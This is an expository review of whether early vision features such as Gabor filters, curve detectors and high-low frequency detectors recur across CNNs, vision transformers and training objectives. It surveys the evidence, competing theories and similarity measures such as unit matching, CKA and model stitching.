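# Limits of early vision feature universality across architectures and training objectives

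## Early vision features and the claim that they are universal

Early vision features are the patterns that the first few layers of an image network respond to, such as edges, colour contrasts, textures, lines and curves. An image network turns the pixels of a picture into an output, usually a label such as "tabby cat", through a series of layers that each work on the output of the layer before. The features form during training, when an algorithm adjusts millions of numerical weights a little at a time to improve the network's answers. Researchers often find much the same early features in separately trained networks, and some infer that these features are universal, meaning that analogous ones will form in different networks and on different tasks.

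### Filters, units and features

Most of this research began with convolutional neural networks (CNNs). The basic part of a CNN is the filter, a small grid of weights, often seven pixels by seven in the first layer, with separate weights for red, green and blue. The network lays the filter over one spot in the image, multiplies each pixel value by the matching weight, adds up the products, then shifts the filter along and does the same again. The sum at position (x, y) is

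a(x, y) = Σ w(i, j, c) · I(x + i, y + j, c) + b

where I is the image, w the weights, b a constant, and the sum runs over the grid positions i, j and the colours c. Most CNNs then replace negative sums with zero. Suppose the weights are positive in the left half of the grid and equally negative in the right half. Over a blank wall the halves cancel. Where a bright area on the left meets a dark one on the right, the sum is large, so the filter detects a vertical edge.

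A unit, or neuron, is one such filter together with its output. Units in the first layer apply their filters to pixels, and units in each later layer apply theirs to the outputs of the previous layer. "Feature" is a looser term, which *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines as a function that turns the input into a single number. *Zoom In* also claims that a network's features correspond to weighted combinations of the units in a layer, often just one unit. A circuit is a set of features plus the weighted connections the network uses to compute some of them from others.

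*Zoom In* belongs to a series of short articles on circuits in the online journal Distill, most of them by researchers at OpenAI. The articles focus mainly on InceptionV1, a 2014 CNN with around 10,000 units, trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet. Its first five layers have 1,056 units, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted into families in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*. A family is a group of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as one shape at ten different angles.

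### Four early families

Gabor filters are striped and localised. Each responds to an edge or grating of one orientation and one spatial frequency (how tightly the stripes are packed). An ideal one has weights that follow a wave fading out from the centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are pixel coordinates rotated to the filter's orientation, λ is the distance from one stripe to the next, σ sets how far the pattern extends, and φ sets where the stripes fall. The formula describes a patch of stripes that fades toward its edges. Learned filters only approximate it, and they almost always come in pairs, one the negative of the other. A single Gabor filter misses edges at some offsets. The next layer combines both members of a pair into a "complex Gabor" unit, whose response depends much less on where the edge lies or which side of it is dark.

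Colour contrast detectors respond to one hue on one side and a roughly opposite hue on the other, as at the edge of a lemon on a blue plate. The *Overview* reports that these detectors and Gabor filters make up most of the first layer in every vision model it examined. InceptionV1's versions are messy, and the *Overview* suggests this may be because the training signal reached its early layers poorly, since the network predates techniques that made deep models easier to train. A later reimplementation has cleaner filters. So even the best-attested recurring features in the field vary in quality with how a network is trained.

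Curve detectors respond to an arc of a preferred orientation, such as the upper left part of a clock's rim. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten of them in the fifth layer of InceptionV1. As an image that excites one of these units is rotated, that unit's response fades and the next unit's rises. Together the ten cover the full circle of orientations, although their radial tuning curves (plots of response against orientation) show gaps. Units that respond to two different arcs help fill these gaps. Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand to check one of the ten, and found that strong responses did go with curves. However, barely visible changes to an artificial curve could shift a unit's response by several standard deviations.

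Nobody had predicted the last of the four families, high-low frequency detectors, which respond where fine detail on one side meets smoothness on the other. In a photograph of a hummingbird, for example, they fire along the line between the sharply focused head feathers and the blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) counts fifteen such units in the fourth layer of InceptionV1 and finds that their main use is in the next layer, where they help detect the boundaries of objects.

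### The claim of 2020 and its evidence

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This universality claim is the last of three that they labelled speculative. They compared the three to Theodor Schwann's 1839 claims about cells, one of which turned out to be badly wrong, and argued that a strong claim can be worth making even if it may fail. Nearly everyone accepts that the first layer of a vision model trained on natural images learns Gabor filters. Olah and colleagues reason that if later layers also learn meaningful features, it would hardly be surprising if the same features formed in different models and connected in the same ways.

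They called their own evidence "anecdotal". They had seen a couple of low-level features recur in AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks, in models trained on Places365 (photographs of scenes) instead of ImageNet, and in plain CNNs that they trained from scratch. Their pictures show curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. All of these networks are CNNs, and the named ones are classifiers trained on ordinary photographs with human labels. The networks therefore differ in depth, wiring and, to some extent, dataset, but not in their basic type or style of training.

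*Zoom In* also warns that the highly correlated units older studies found in different networks may not be the same feature. For example, a fur texture detector and a dog body detector would fire on many of the same photographs, but they are different features in important ways. Better evidence would characterise several features closely, show that they form in many models, and then show that the pattern of weights between them is the same. Cammarata and colleagues planned three articles on curve detectors, covering their behaviour, their circuits and how they compare across models. Distill's list of the series does not include the comparison article, and it describes the series as early-stage exploratory research.

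Others have since built tools for the comparison. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan and colleagues (2025) trained one dictionary of features to account for the activity of several vision models, and the shared features included low-level colours and textures. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) looks for circuits common to pairs of large vision models, and finds that a few hundred shared features typically yield 89 to 98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. These results are much stronger evidence than anecdotes, but both methods optimise for what the models have in common, so they are better suited to showing that overlap exists than to finding its limits. Classification accuracy also does not isolate the early layers.

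### Three strengths of the claim

"Universal" can mean more or less, and the evidence thins out as the meaning gets stronger.

The weakest version of the claim is that the same kinds of feature appear in every network of the relevant sort, so any such network will have some curve detectors, for example. The pictures in *Zoom In* support this for CNNs. So does an unusual experiment in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020), which trained a network on ImageNet with half its units forced to come in sixteen rotated copies. The network's accuracy was "abysmal", but it still learned recognisable curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parting fur.

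A stronger version of the claim is that the same complete families appear across networks, with every orientation present. The network whose designers built in the rotated copies is not evidence for this. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does give some evidence. It reports that AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 each have their own family of high-low frequency detectors covering the full 360 degrees, at similar depths (29 to 33% of the way up the network). For an AlexNet trained on scenes, it reports only candidate detectors, in three orientations, which is enough for the mild version of the claim but not for this one. Families can also have missing members. The *Overview* says that some of its families are only categories of convenience, which makes it hard to decide what counts as "the same family" in a second network.

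The strongest version of the claim is that the same circuits compute the features across networks. In InceptionV1, each high-low frequency detector takes input from one group of units that respond to fine texture and another that respond to coarse texture. On one side of its window it adds the fine-texture inputs and subtracts the coarse-texture ones, and on the other side it does the reverse. This pattern of weights rotates from one detector in the family to the next. A standard factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights by a few simple components, recovered the same two groups of inputs in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. InceptionV1 has a narrow layer at this point that might have produced the split by itself, but the split also appears in networks without that layer. The evidence for curves is narrower. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) worked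 out the algorithm and rebuilt it by setting weights by hand, which is an impressive check on the explanation, but only for InceptionV1.

The ranking is less clear outside vision. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes networks that learn clock-style arithmetic with qualitatively different circuits but share one overall algorithm. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make a related distinction between weak universality, where networks converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, and strong universality, where the internal representations themselves converge. They judge the weak form supported and the strong form less so, partly because similarity scores for representations have proved fragile.

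### Four contrasts that test it

Since the networks of 2020 were so alike, the informative comparisons are with networks that differ in kind.

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels a side, and multiplies the pixels of each patch by a learned table of weights. The resulting lists of numbers then pass through layers of attention. One can read the table as a bank of filters and look for Gabor patterns in it. But an early unit in a CNN receives input from only a small region of the image, whereas attention lets every patch take in information from every other from the first layer on. A ViT also applies its table once per patch instead of shifting it pixel by pixel, so an edge that moves slightly within a patch is multiplied by different weights.

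Adversarial training changes the examples and can leave the architecture alone. An adversarial example is an image with a small alteration, often invisible to people, that someone has computed in order to make a network answer wrongly. Standard training lowers the average error on ordinary images. Adversarial training lowers the error on the worst nearby image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

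For each image x with label y, training searches for the perturbation δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the error L, then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the altered image. A network trained this way is called robust, and one trained on ordinary images is called standard. The curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues studied also respond to short lines sticking out at right angles from the curve, a quirk they call combing. They did not know whether combing would persist in robust networks.

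Supervised training relies on labels that people have given the images. Self-supervised training makes a task from the images themselves, such as filling in hidden patches or producing similar outputs for two crops of the same photograph. The training set can affect features even in quite early layers. InceptionV1, for example, has detectors for parting fur in its fifth layer, probably because ImageNet contains so many dogs. Comparing supervised and self-supervised networks matters because a supervised network alone can't show whether such detectors form because the images contain dogs or because the network has to tell a hundred breeds apart.

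The remaining contrast concerns behaviour. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, devised the cue-conflict test, which uses images with the shape of one class and the texture of another. They made 1,280 of them with style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture in the texture of a second. Given a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard ResNet-50 answered "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence. Shape bias is the share of correct answers that follow the shape, where either the shape's class or the texture's class counts as correct:

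shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People went by shape in 95.9% of their correct answers, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16, so all four networks had a texture bias. GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the network with the well-studied curve detectors. Evidently, a network can have early shape detectors and still classify mostly by texture. The bias can also change without a change in architecture. When Geirhos and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%.

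### Why the limits matter

According to Olah and colleagues, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it across models if the strongest form of the universality claim were true. If the claim were mostly false, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. The group thought that the study of circuits could continue even then, in a reduced form.

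There is also a problem of evidence, because many different mechanistic explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, and then enumerated the possible mechanistic explanations of it. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, with an average of more than 500 consistent interpretations per circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. These networks are far smaller than those used in practice, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the problem persists in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, while leaving open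 whether it affects circuits made of features.

If one explanation keeps appearing in separately trained networks and its rivals do not, that seems a reason to prefer it and to think it reflects something real rather than an accident of one network or of the method. Barez and colleagues include a version of this test in their proposed standards. Researchers would run the interpretability method under several random seeds, measure how well the resulting features or circuits agree, and report separately any that appear under only some of the seeds.

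Such agreement is stronger evidence when the networks have less in common. Two copies of InceptionV1 trained on the same photographs differ in little but their random starting weights, so a feature found in both may reflect the architecture or the data. Finding the same feature in a CNN and a ViT, or in networks trained with and without labels, would rule out more alternatives. For recurrence to favor one explanation, rival explanations must fail to recur, but Méloux and colleagues repeatedly found multiple explanations as they changed the seed. A feature's absence from other networks also wouldn't refute the account of it, since a correct account of curve detectors in InceptionV1 would still be correct if no other network had them.

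## Three views of how far the claim reaches

Almost everyone agrees that some early features recur across networks, but there is disagreement about why. The reason determines how far we can extrapolate from the networks already examined. If visual tasks largely determine which early features a network learns, a new architecture should learn much the same ones. If the features depend on the training photographs and procedure, changing either could change them. A third possibility is that networks have more in common in how they group foods or animals than in their early features.

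### Few good solutions to hard tasks

The most ambitious view is that hard visual tasks have few good solutions, so the networks that solve them must converge, and their remaining differences are variations on shared features. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) state this view and prove a version of it in *Contravariance Theory*. They mainly want to explain why networks resemble brains, but they also note that Gabor-like filters appear in the early layers of AlexNet, which was trained only to label images correctly.

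Rosa Cao and Yamins had already argued informally for this premise in 2024. They reasoned that, for a network of a given size, a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions should be more alike. They called this contravariance because the spread of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder.

A proof needs an exact meaning for "alike", and Yamins and Nayebi use two. Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if one linear map, plus a constant, turns A's activity into B's for every input x in the task:

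z_B(x) = T · z_A(x) + a

Here z lists the units' sums before the network replaces negative values with zero. The map T can mix units freely, so a curve detector in A might correspond to a combination of forty units in B. Strong alignment rules this out because it requires each unit in A to match a single unit in B, apart from a rescaling.

One would expect weak alignment to be much the more common of the two. The first main theorem shows that under certain conditions they coincide. Suppose A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. Between those layers each unit's negative sums become zero, so its output has a kink at the inputs where the sum crosses zero. A linear map of this kind can't erase a kink. If linear maps relate the two networks both before and after this step, the kinks must fall at the same inputs, and that ties individual units together. The argument covers only units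 that the task uses, meaning that its inputs fall on both sides of the kink and the next layer gives the output some weight. It yields

share of A's units with a match in B ≥ m / d

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the fewest used units with which any network of that architecture could solve the task. If the layer has 100 units and no network could manage with fewer than 80, at least 80 of them match. A "hard" task, in this theory, is one that needs most of the layer, which is not quite the everyday sense.

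The second main theorem, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, offers an explanation for why two networks would be weakly aligned in the first place. If they are weakly aligned at the last layer, their units also match at every earlier layer, provided that the layers are minimal (roughly, that no unit duplicates work the others already do). Exceptions can occur, but they make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that, for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, convergence between networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable".

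They leave two assumptions for others to check. The first is that training does not steer networks towards the exceptional weights, and they see no reason why it should. The second is that real networks are not far from minimal, which might be false because most have many more weights than they need. They reply that m should be compared with the number of units in a layer, and they guess that this ratio is often moderate or high. Measuring it would require pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

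For early vision there is a further difficulty. Real networks agree only approximately at the output, and the approximate version of the theorem guarantees that

matched share at layer r ≥ 1 − e² · (L_r · … · L_{s−1})² / ((1 − θ)² · d_r)

where e is the mismatch at the last layer s, θ sets how close a match must be to count, and each L limits how much the mismatch can grow over one step back towards the input. The Ls multiply. If every one of them were 1.5, going back ten layers would inflate e² more than 3,000 times, and the guarantee would probably be worthless. If they are below 1 the problem disappears, but Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated them for any standard architecture. The theorem may therefore promise least about the first few layers, which are the farthest from the output.

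Both theorems also compare solutions to the same task, so they can apply to a CNN and a ViT trained on the same labels, but not to a classifier and a network trained without labels. Yamins and Nayebi find that in a transformer, the matches should appear inside the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer, but not in the residual stream, the running total to which those parts add their results. For networks trained on different tasks, Huh and colleagues (2024) propose the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that the networks converge because their data reflect the same world. Yamins and Nayebi regard its support as mostly empirical and the similarity it predicts as much lower.

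### Rosetta neurons

Single units sometimes match across tasks. In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) compared eight models: three ResNet-50s (one trained with labels, one with self-supervision and one with image captions), two self-supervised ViTs, and three networks that generate images. They produced 1,600 images with a generator, ran them through the recognition models, and correlated each unit's responses, position by position, with those of every unit in the generator. A pair counted only if each unit was among the other's five closest matches. After merging near-duplicates, they typically found about 50 concepts that recurred in all the models under comparison. Some were object parts, such as noses and ears, and others were simpler, such as contours, shading and the colour red.

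Fifty matches is not many for networks with thousands of units. The matching ignored depth, so a match does not show that two early layers are alike. Correlation can also mislead, as *Zoom In* warned. In one picture of a dog with its mouth shut, a matched pair still responded where the tongue would normally be.

*Rosetta Neurons* also explains convergence differently from Yamins and Nayebi. Its results are evidence for convergence, but it attributes this to concepts "inherently embedded in the natural world" and does not mention the few-solutions view, that good solutions are scarce.

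In a follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted matched units in vision models with between 80 million and 5 billion parameters. The count grew in proportion to the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with fifteen times as many units therefore has only four to seven times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction shrinks. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the most useful features each have a dedicated unit, which makes them recognisable across networks, while less useful features share units in combinations that vary from network to network. An unmatched unit could therefore still contain shared features, in a different mixture.

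This counts somewhat against the few-solutions view but doesn't refute it. Yamins and Nayebi suspect that large models use their extra capacity, and if so, we would expect the extra units to match too. However, the vision comparisons paired image generators with recognition models, which have different tasks, so the theorems don't strictly apply.

### Common images and common training

Early features may instead recur because nearly all networks learn from similar photographs and by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. Whatever a photograph shows, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and edges usually continue for some distance. If these similarities in data and training are enough to produce Gabor filters, the filters' recurrence is weak evidence about what recognising objects requires.

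This view is appealing because it is easy to test. Early features should stay the same when the task changes but the images and training algorithm do not, and they should change when the images or the algorithm do. Chowers and Weiss argue for a view of this kind for the first layer of CNNs. *Rosetta Neurons* also emphasizes the visual world but makes no claim about the training algorithm.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in the control experiments of *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They scored how consistently a network's ways of grouping photographs reappear in other networks, from about 0 (chance) to 1, and included 79 untrained architectures with random weights. These untrained networks averaged 0.047 when compared with trained networks, barely above the 0.030 for random noise. They averaged 0.223 when compared with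 one another, slightly above the 0.196 that trained networks average among themselves.

Untrained networks can have a good deal in common simply because they process the same images with related architectures. The fact that a feature recurs across networks is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a task requires it. But the features that untrained networks share are mostly different from those that trained networks share, so training also contributes something. Comparing trained and untrained networks cannot show whether that contribution comes from the task or the learning algorithm, because untrained networks lack both.

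Other comparisons in the study separate the causes better. Mahner and colleagues compared 25 ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks. Those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most widely shared groupings, and those trained on two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise had the least widely shared. The training images also mattered. In a set of four models that differed only in training data, the one trained on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. Both comparisons concern the penultimate layer, just before the output, so common images and training could still explain the early layers even if they cannot explain the late ones.

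### Shared concepts and separate details

A third view is that low-level features depend on the model, and that the features networks share most are more conceptual. Mahner and colleagues come closest to stating this view, and their main analysis is the best evidence for it.

They ran 22,248 photographs, twelve for each of 1,854 kinds of object, through 162 vision models and recorded the activity of the penultimate layer. For each model they calculated how similar that activity was for every pair of photographs. They then approximated the resulting table S with 50 dimensions:

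S ≈ W · Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in W

Each column of W is a dimension that gives every photograph a score. One dimension might give high scores to food and another to round, shiny objects. To see whether a dimension recurs across models, Mahner and colleagues paired the 50 dimensions of one model one to one with the 50 of another, choosing the pairs that maximized total similarity. They corrected for the matches that shuffled photographs produce by chance, then averaged each dimension's result over the other 161 models to get its universality score.

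The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores between 0.0003 and 0.54. The top score is better than it looks, because even repeated analyses of a single model have a median agreement of only 0.84. Volunteers then looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged whether they shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% were semantic or mixed. Only 4% had no clear content, compared with 78% of the least universal.

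Among 64 ImageNet classifiers, architecture had no significant effect on universality, and larger or more accurate models did not have more universal dimensions. The accuracy result is also a problem for the few-solutions view. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that test performance indicates how much of a layer the task uses, in which case more accurate networks should have more in common. However, ImageNet accuracy is only a rough measure of how much of a layer the task uses, and dimensions of similarity are not the same as units.

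The positive half of the third view therefore looks solid, at least near the output. There is less evidence for the negative half, that low-level features are specific to each model. Raters called about the same share of dimensions "visual" at every level of universality. When Mahner and colleagues predicted the dimensions from simple image statistics such as colour, edges and contrast, how well the prediction worked was essentially uncorrelated with universality. The least universal dimensions differ from the rest mainly in that people can't tell what they represent.

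The choice of layer matters even more. A penultimate layer feeds directly into the network's answer, so one would expect to find concepts there. Mahner and colleagues accordingly repeated the analysis at three earlier depths, measured as a fraction of the way through each network's processing blocks:

| Depth | Mean universality | Correlation between universality and semantic or mixed content |
|---|---|---|
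| Early (0.1) | 0.377 | 0.26 |
| Middle (0.5) | 0.349 | 0.31 |
| Late (0.9) | 0.243 | 0.48 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.196 | 0.61 |

Universality was highest in the early layers, where raters called only 3% of the dimensions semantic and 14% mixed. Mean universality is not strictly comparable across depths, because each dimension is compared only with dimensions at the same depth in other models. Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that early features are the model-specific ones. Mahner and colleagues do not make that claim, and they mention in passing that researchers have long known that edges and colours are shared. The third view is defensible in a narrower form, which is that the dimensions that recur near the output tend to be conceptual.

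A score of 0.377 also does not mean that curve detectors recur, because a dimension here is a way of ranking whole photographs. Two networks could rank photographs alike even if their curve detectors were tuned differently or one network had none.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as the same feature. Someone looking for curve detectors in a ViT might require a single matching unit, a direction that mixes many units, or only a similar grouping of images, and the choice can reverse the answer. Untrained networks share many groupings by Mahner and colleagues' measure, but Dravid and colleagues found very few matching units in them. Researchers have also summarized the same 2021 comparison of CNNs and ViTs in opposite ways. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, describe it as showing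 divergence in early layers and convergence in later ones, while Yamins and Nayebi cite it as evidence that the correspondence between layers is broadly preserved.

The views also differ on why features recur. Settling this requires experiments that remove one possible cause at a time. For example, training on the same photographs with meaningless labels would remove the task but keep the images and the algorithm.

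The remaining disagreement is about which changes to a network alter its early features. Replacing a CNN with a ViT doesn't change the task, so on the few-solutions view the early features should remain, at least in the parts of the transformer where units can match those in the CNN. On the strong form of the third view, the two networks should differ most in their early layers.

Adversarial training arguably makes the task harder. If harder tasks have fewer solutions, networks trained this way should resemble one another more than standard networks do. Adversarial training also alters the training images, so if image statistics shape the early filters, those filters should change.

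The zippering theorem doesn't cover self-supervised training, which changes the task, but we would still expect shared images and training to produce similar early features. According to Lu and colleagues, a 2021 comparison found supervised and self-supervised networks strikingly similar in their intermediate layers and different in their final ones, which fits that expectation.

Cue bias is harder to place. Stylized-ImageNet, from Geirhos and colleagues, keeps ImageNet's labels but changes the textures, so if early features follow image statistics, training on it should change them along with the network's shape bias. If those features stay the same, the bias probably lies in how later layers use them.

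## How the choice of comparison decides whether two features count as the same

Suppose a researcher finds a curve detector in one network and wants to know whether a second network has it too. The two networks' units have no common order and may differ in number, so there is no obvious place to look. Any comparison method has to ignore some differences between networks. The strictest methods ignore little more than the order of the units. Looser ones also ignore how a layer divides its information among its units, so they may find a shared feature where a strict method finds none.

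### Matching units

The strictest common method looks for a partner for every unit. A researcher shows both networks the same images and calculates the correlation between the responses of each unit in A and each unit in B. Then an algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing π with the highest average:

score = max over π of (1/N) · Σ corr(a_i, b_π(i))

Here a_i and b_j are the responses of single units, and each layer has N units. The score ignores only the order of the units and the strength of their responses.

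Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared networks with the same AlexNet-like architecture, trained on ImageNet from different random starting weights. The networks' accuracies were almost identical, between 58.65% and 58.84%. Many first-layer units had a nearly perfect counterpart in another network, but for some the best correlation was only about 0.3. The share of units with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

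Two networks can represent the same feature even when a unit in one has no close match in the other. If one network uses six units to represent faces and another uses five, one-to-one pairing matches the sixth unit with an almost unrelated one. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty for using many. At a penalty that balanced accuracy and simplicity well, predictions used an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They concluded that small groups of units represent the same information in both networks but divide it differently among individual units. In the deeper layers, even sums without the penalty predicted poorly, and Li and colleagues did not know why.

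One-to-one matching also requires layers of equal size. An easy fix is to match every unit in A to its best partner in B, even if that partner is already matched, but this inflates the scores of large layers. For example, suppose X and Y have three units each and nothing in common, while Z has six units that copy all of X and Y. Every unit in X and Y then has a perfect partner in Z, which wrongly suggests that X and Y are alike.

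Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, solved this by letting units split their matches:

score = max over P of Σ P_ij · corr(a_i, b_j)

Each P_ij is the share of the matching that goes to one pair. No share can be negative, every unit in A has the same total, and so does every unit in B. Half of Z's total must now go to units that X lacks, so X and Z score 0.5. With layers of equal size, soft matching gives the same answer as one-to-one matching. It still must match every unit, even one with no real counterpart. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla have since proposed a version for networks in which only some units correspond (listed under 2026 in the ML Anthology index).

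### Comparing whole layers

CKA does not pair units at all. It measures whether two layers treat the same images as similar. Let X be a table with one row per image and one column per unit in A, let Y be the same for B, and subtract each column's mean. The usual linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top line adds up the squared covariances between every unit in A and every unit in B, apart from a constant, and the bottom line scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. CKA ignores overall scale and any rotation or reflection of a layer's axes, where each axis is the activity of one unit.

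In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced CKA and argued that a similarity measure should ignore rotations. In a linear network whose starting weights have no preferred direction, gradient descent is as likely to produce one set of axes as a rotated set. They argued against ignoring every invertible linear map, because a measure that does so gives the same result for any two full-rank layers with at least as many units as images. Using CKA, they found that early layers, but not later ones, were similar in networks trained on different datasets.

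Khosla and Williams reply that real networks are not linear. Most CNNs set negative sums to zero separately for each unit, which may make some axes better than others. To show what CKA misses, they applied a random rotation to the set of 64 first-layer filters of an AlexNet. Hardly any edge detectors remained visible, yet the original and rotated sets are equivalent under CKA. A high CKA score between two first layers therefore does not prove that both contain Gabor filters. Similar energy profiles do not prove it either, because they describe only how strongly a whole set of filters responds to each principal component of image patches.

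They also tested whether the axes of trained networks are arbitrary by gradually rotating one network's axes and recalculating the soft-matching score at each step. The score fell steadily as the rotation grew, in both early and late layers. This held for two ResNet20s with different seeds, for a ResNet20 and a VGG16, and for networks trained on two different sets of small photographs. So single units recur across networks more often than chance would predict, at least in CNNs.

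CKA is biased upwards when there are few images and many units, a problem that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses. Two layers that each have p units and produce independent random noise score roughly p / (n + p) on n images. With 1,000 units each, they would score about 0.91 on 100 images and 0.09 on 10,000. Extreme values can also distort the score, because the formula squares the responses. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) tests measures by altering only 2% of the points, on the reasoning that a reliable score should stay close to 1. It recommends ordinal measures, whose error depends only on the proportion of outliers.

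### Stitching

In stitching, the test is whether one network can use another's features. A researcher feeds the lower layers of B into the upper layers of A through a small connector, trains only the connector, and measures the penalty:

penalty = error of the stitched network − error of A

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used a connector that mixes units within each image position but not across positions. Stitching with this connector is looser than CKA in most respects because the connector can stretch, discard or recombine units. For example, adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer would lower CKA, but the connector could drop them. Stitching is stricter about image positions, since shuffling them within a layer leaves CKA unchanged but the connector cannot undo the shuffle.

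Bansal and colleagues stitched together pairs of networks that differed only in their seed and training sample, including five kinds of CNN and a ViT. The error rose by at most about three percentage points at any layer. They then trained networks with some or all of the labels randomised. The first half of these networks' layers worked as well as a standard network's when up to half the labels were random, but not when all of them were. This suggests that the task affects what the first half of a network learns, though perhaps not what its first layer learns.

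A low stitching penalty is weaker evidence of similarity in early layers than in late ones. As a control, Bansal and colleagues stitched untrained lower layers to a trained network, and the penalty was high mainly when they replaced many layers. Random early filters probably preserve much of the information in an image, which the layers above can use. Stitching and CKA can also give conflicting results for trained networks, as they did for one trained with the self-supervised method SimCLR.

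### One plane, two sets of axes

A small example shows how far the methods can diverge. Network A has two uncorrelated units, a₁ and a₂, with equal variance. Network B has the same plane of activity rotated by 45 degrees:

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂) / √2  and  b₂ = (a₂ − a₁) / √2

The correlation between a₁ and b₁ is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and so is the correlation between a₂ and b₂. No other pairing gives a higher correlation. For CKA, XᵀX and YᵀY are both a constant c times the identity matrix, and YᵀX is c times a rotation. The numerator of the formula is 2c² and the denominator is (c√2)², which is also 2c², so CKA is 1.

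| Method | Result for A and B |
|---|---|
| One-to-one or soft matching | 0.71 |
| CKA | 1 |
| Stitching with a linear connector | No penalty |

The stitching result assumes that the connector joins the networks before they replace negative sums with zero. That step discards some information, so a linear connector placed after it may not be able to undo the rotation. The value of 0.71 is well above the threshold of 0.5 that Li and colleagues used, even though each unit in B is an equal mixture of two units in A.

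Someone who thinks that common images and training explain recurrence could accept the CKA score as enough. In that case, the photographs would determine the plane, and the random starting weights might determine the angle. Someone who holds the strong form of the view that low-level features depend on the model would care more about the score of 0.71, because it shows that the two networks divide the same information differently.

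The example should be rare if the few-solutions view is right, and Yamins and Nayebi conclude from their theorems that the choice of measure hardly matters for minimal solutions to hard tasks. If two trained networks did look like A and B at adjacent layers, either they would not be using all their units for the task or some other condition of the theorems would not hold. Ordinary networks may not meet those conditions, so for now the choice of measure matters.

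### Comparing what the features respond to

All these methods rely on a sample of images, usually photographs. Tuning curves test a feature's content more directly, because they record its response to artificial stimuli that vary in one property, such as the orientation of an arc. Suppose a₁ responds to vertical edges and a₂ to horizontal ones. The tuning curve of a₁ has one peak and that of b₁ has two, so they would not count as the same detector.

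Artificial stimuli deal with the problem *Zoom In* raised about fur and dogs, because they can show fur without a dog. But a tuning curve covers only the properties someone thought to vary. For example, testing curve detectors with plain arcs would not reveal combing, which is their response to short lines that stick out from the curve.

A researcher can also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to look for features that no single unit represents. An SAE approximates a layer's activity x as

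x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

where each d_i is a direction in the layer, f_i(x) is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate approximation that uses few active features at a time. In the example, this might recover A's detectors from B's units. If vertical and horizontal edges seldom occur at the same spot, the sparsest description of B uses one direction for each.

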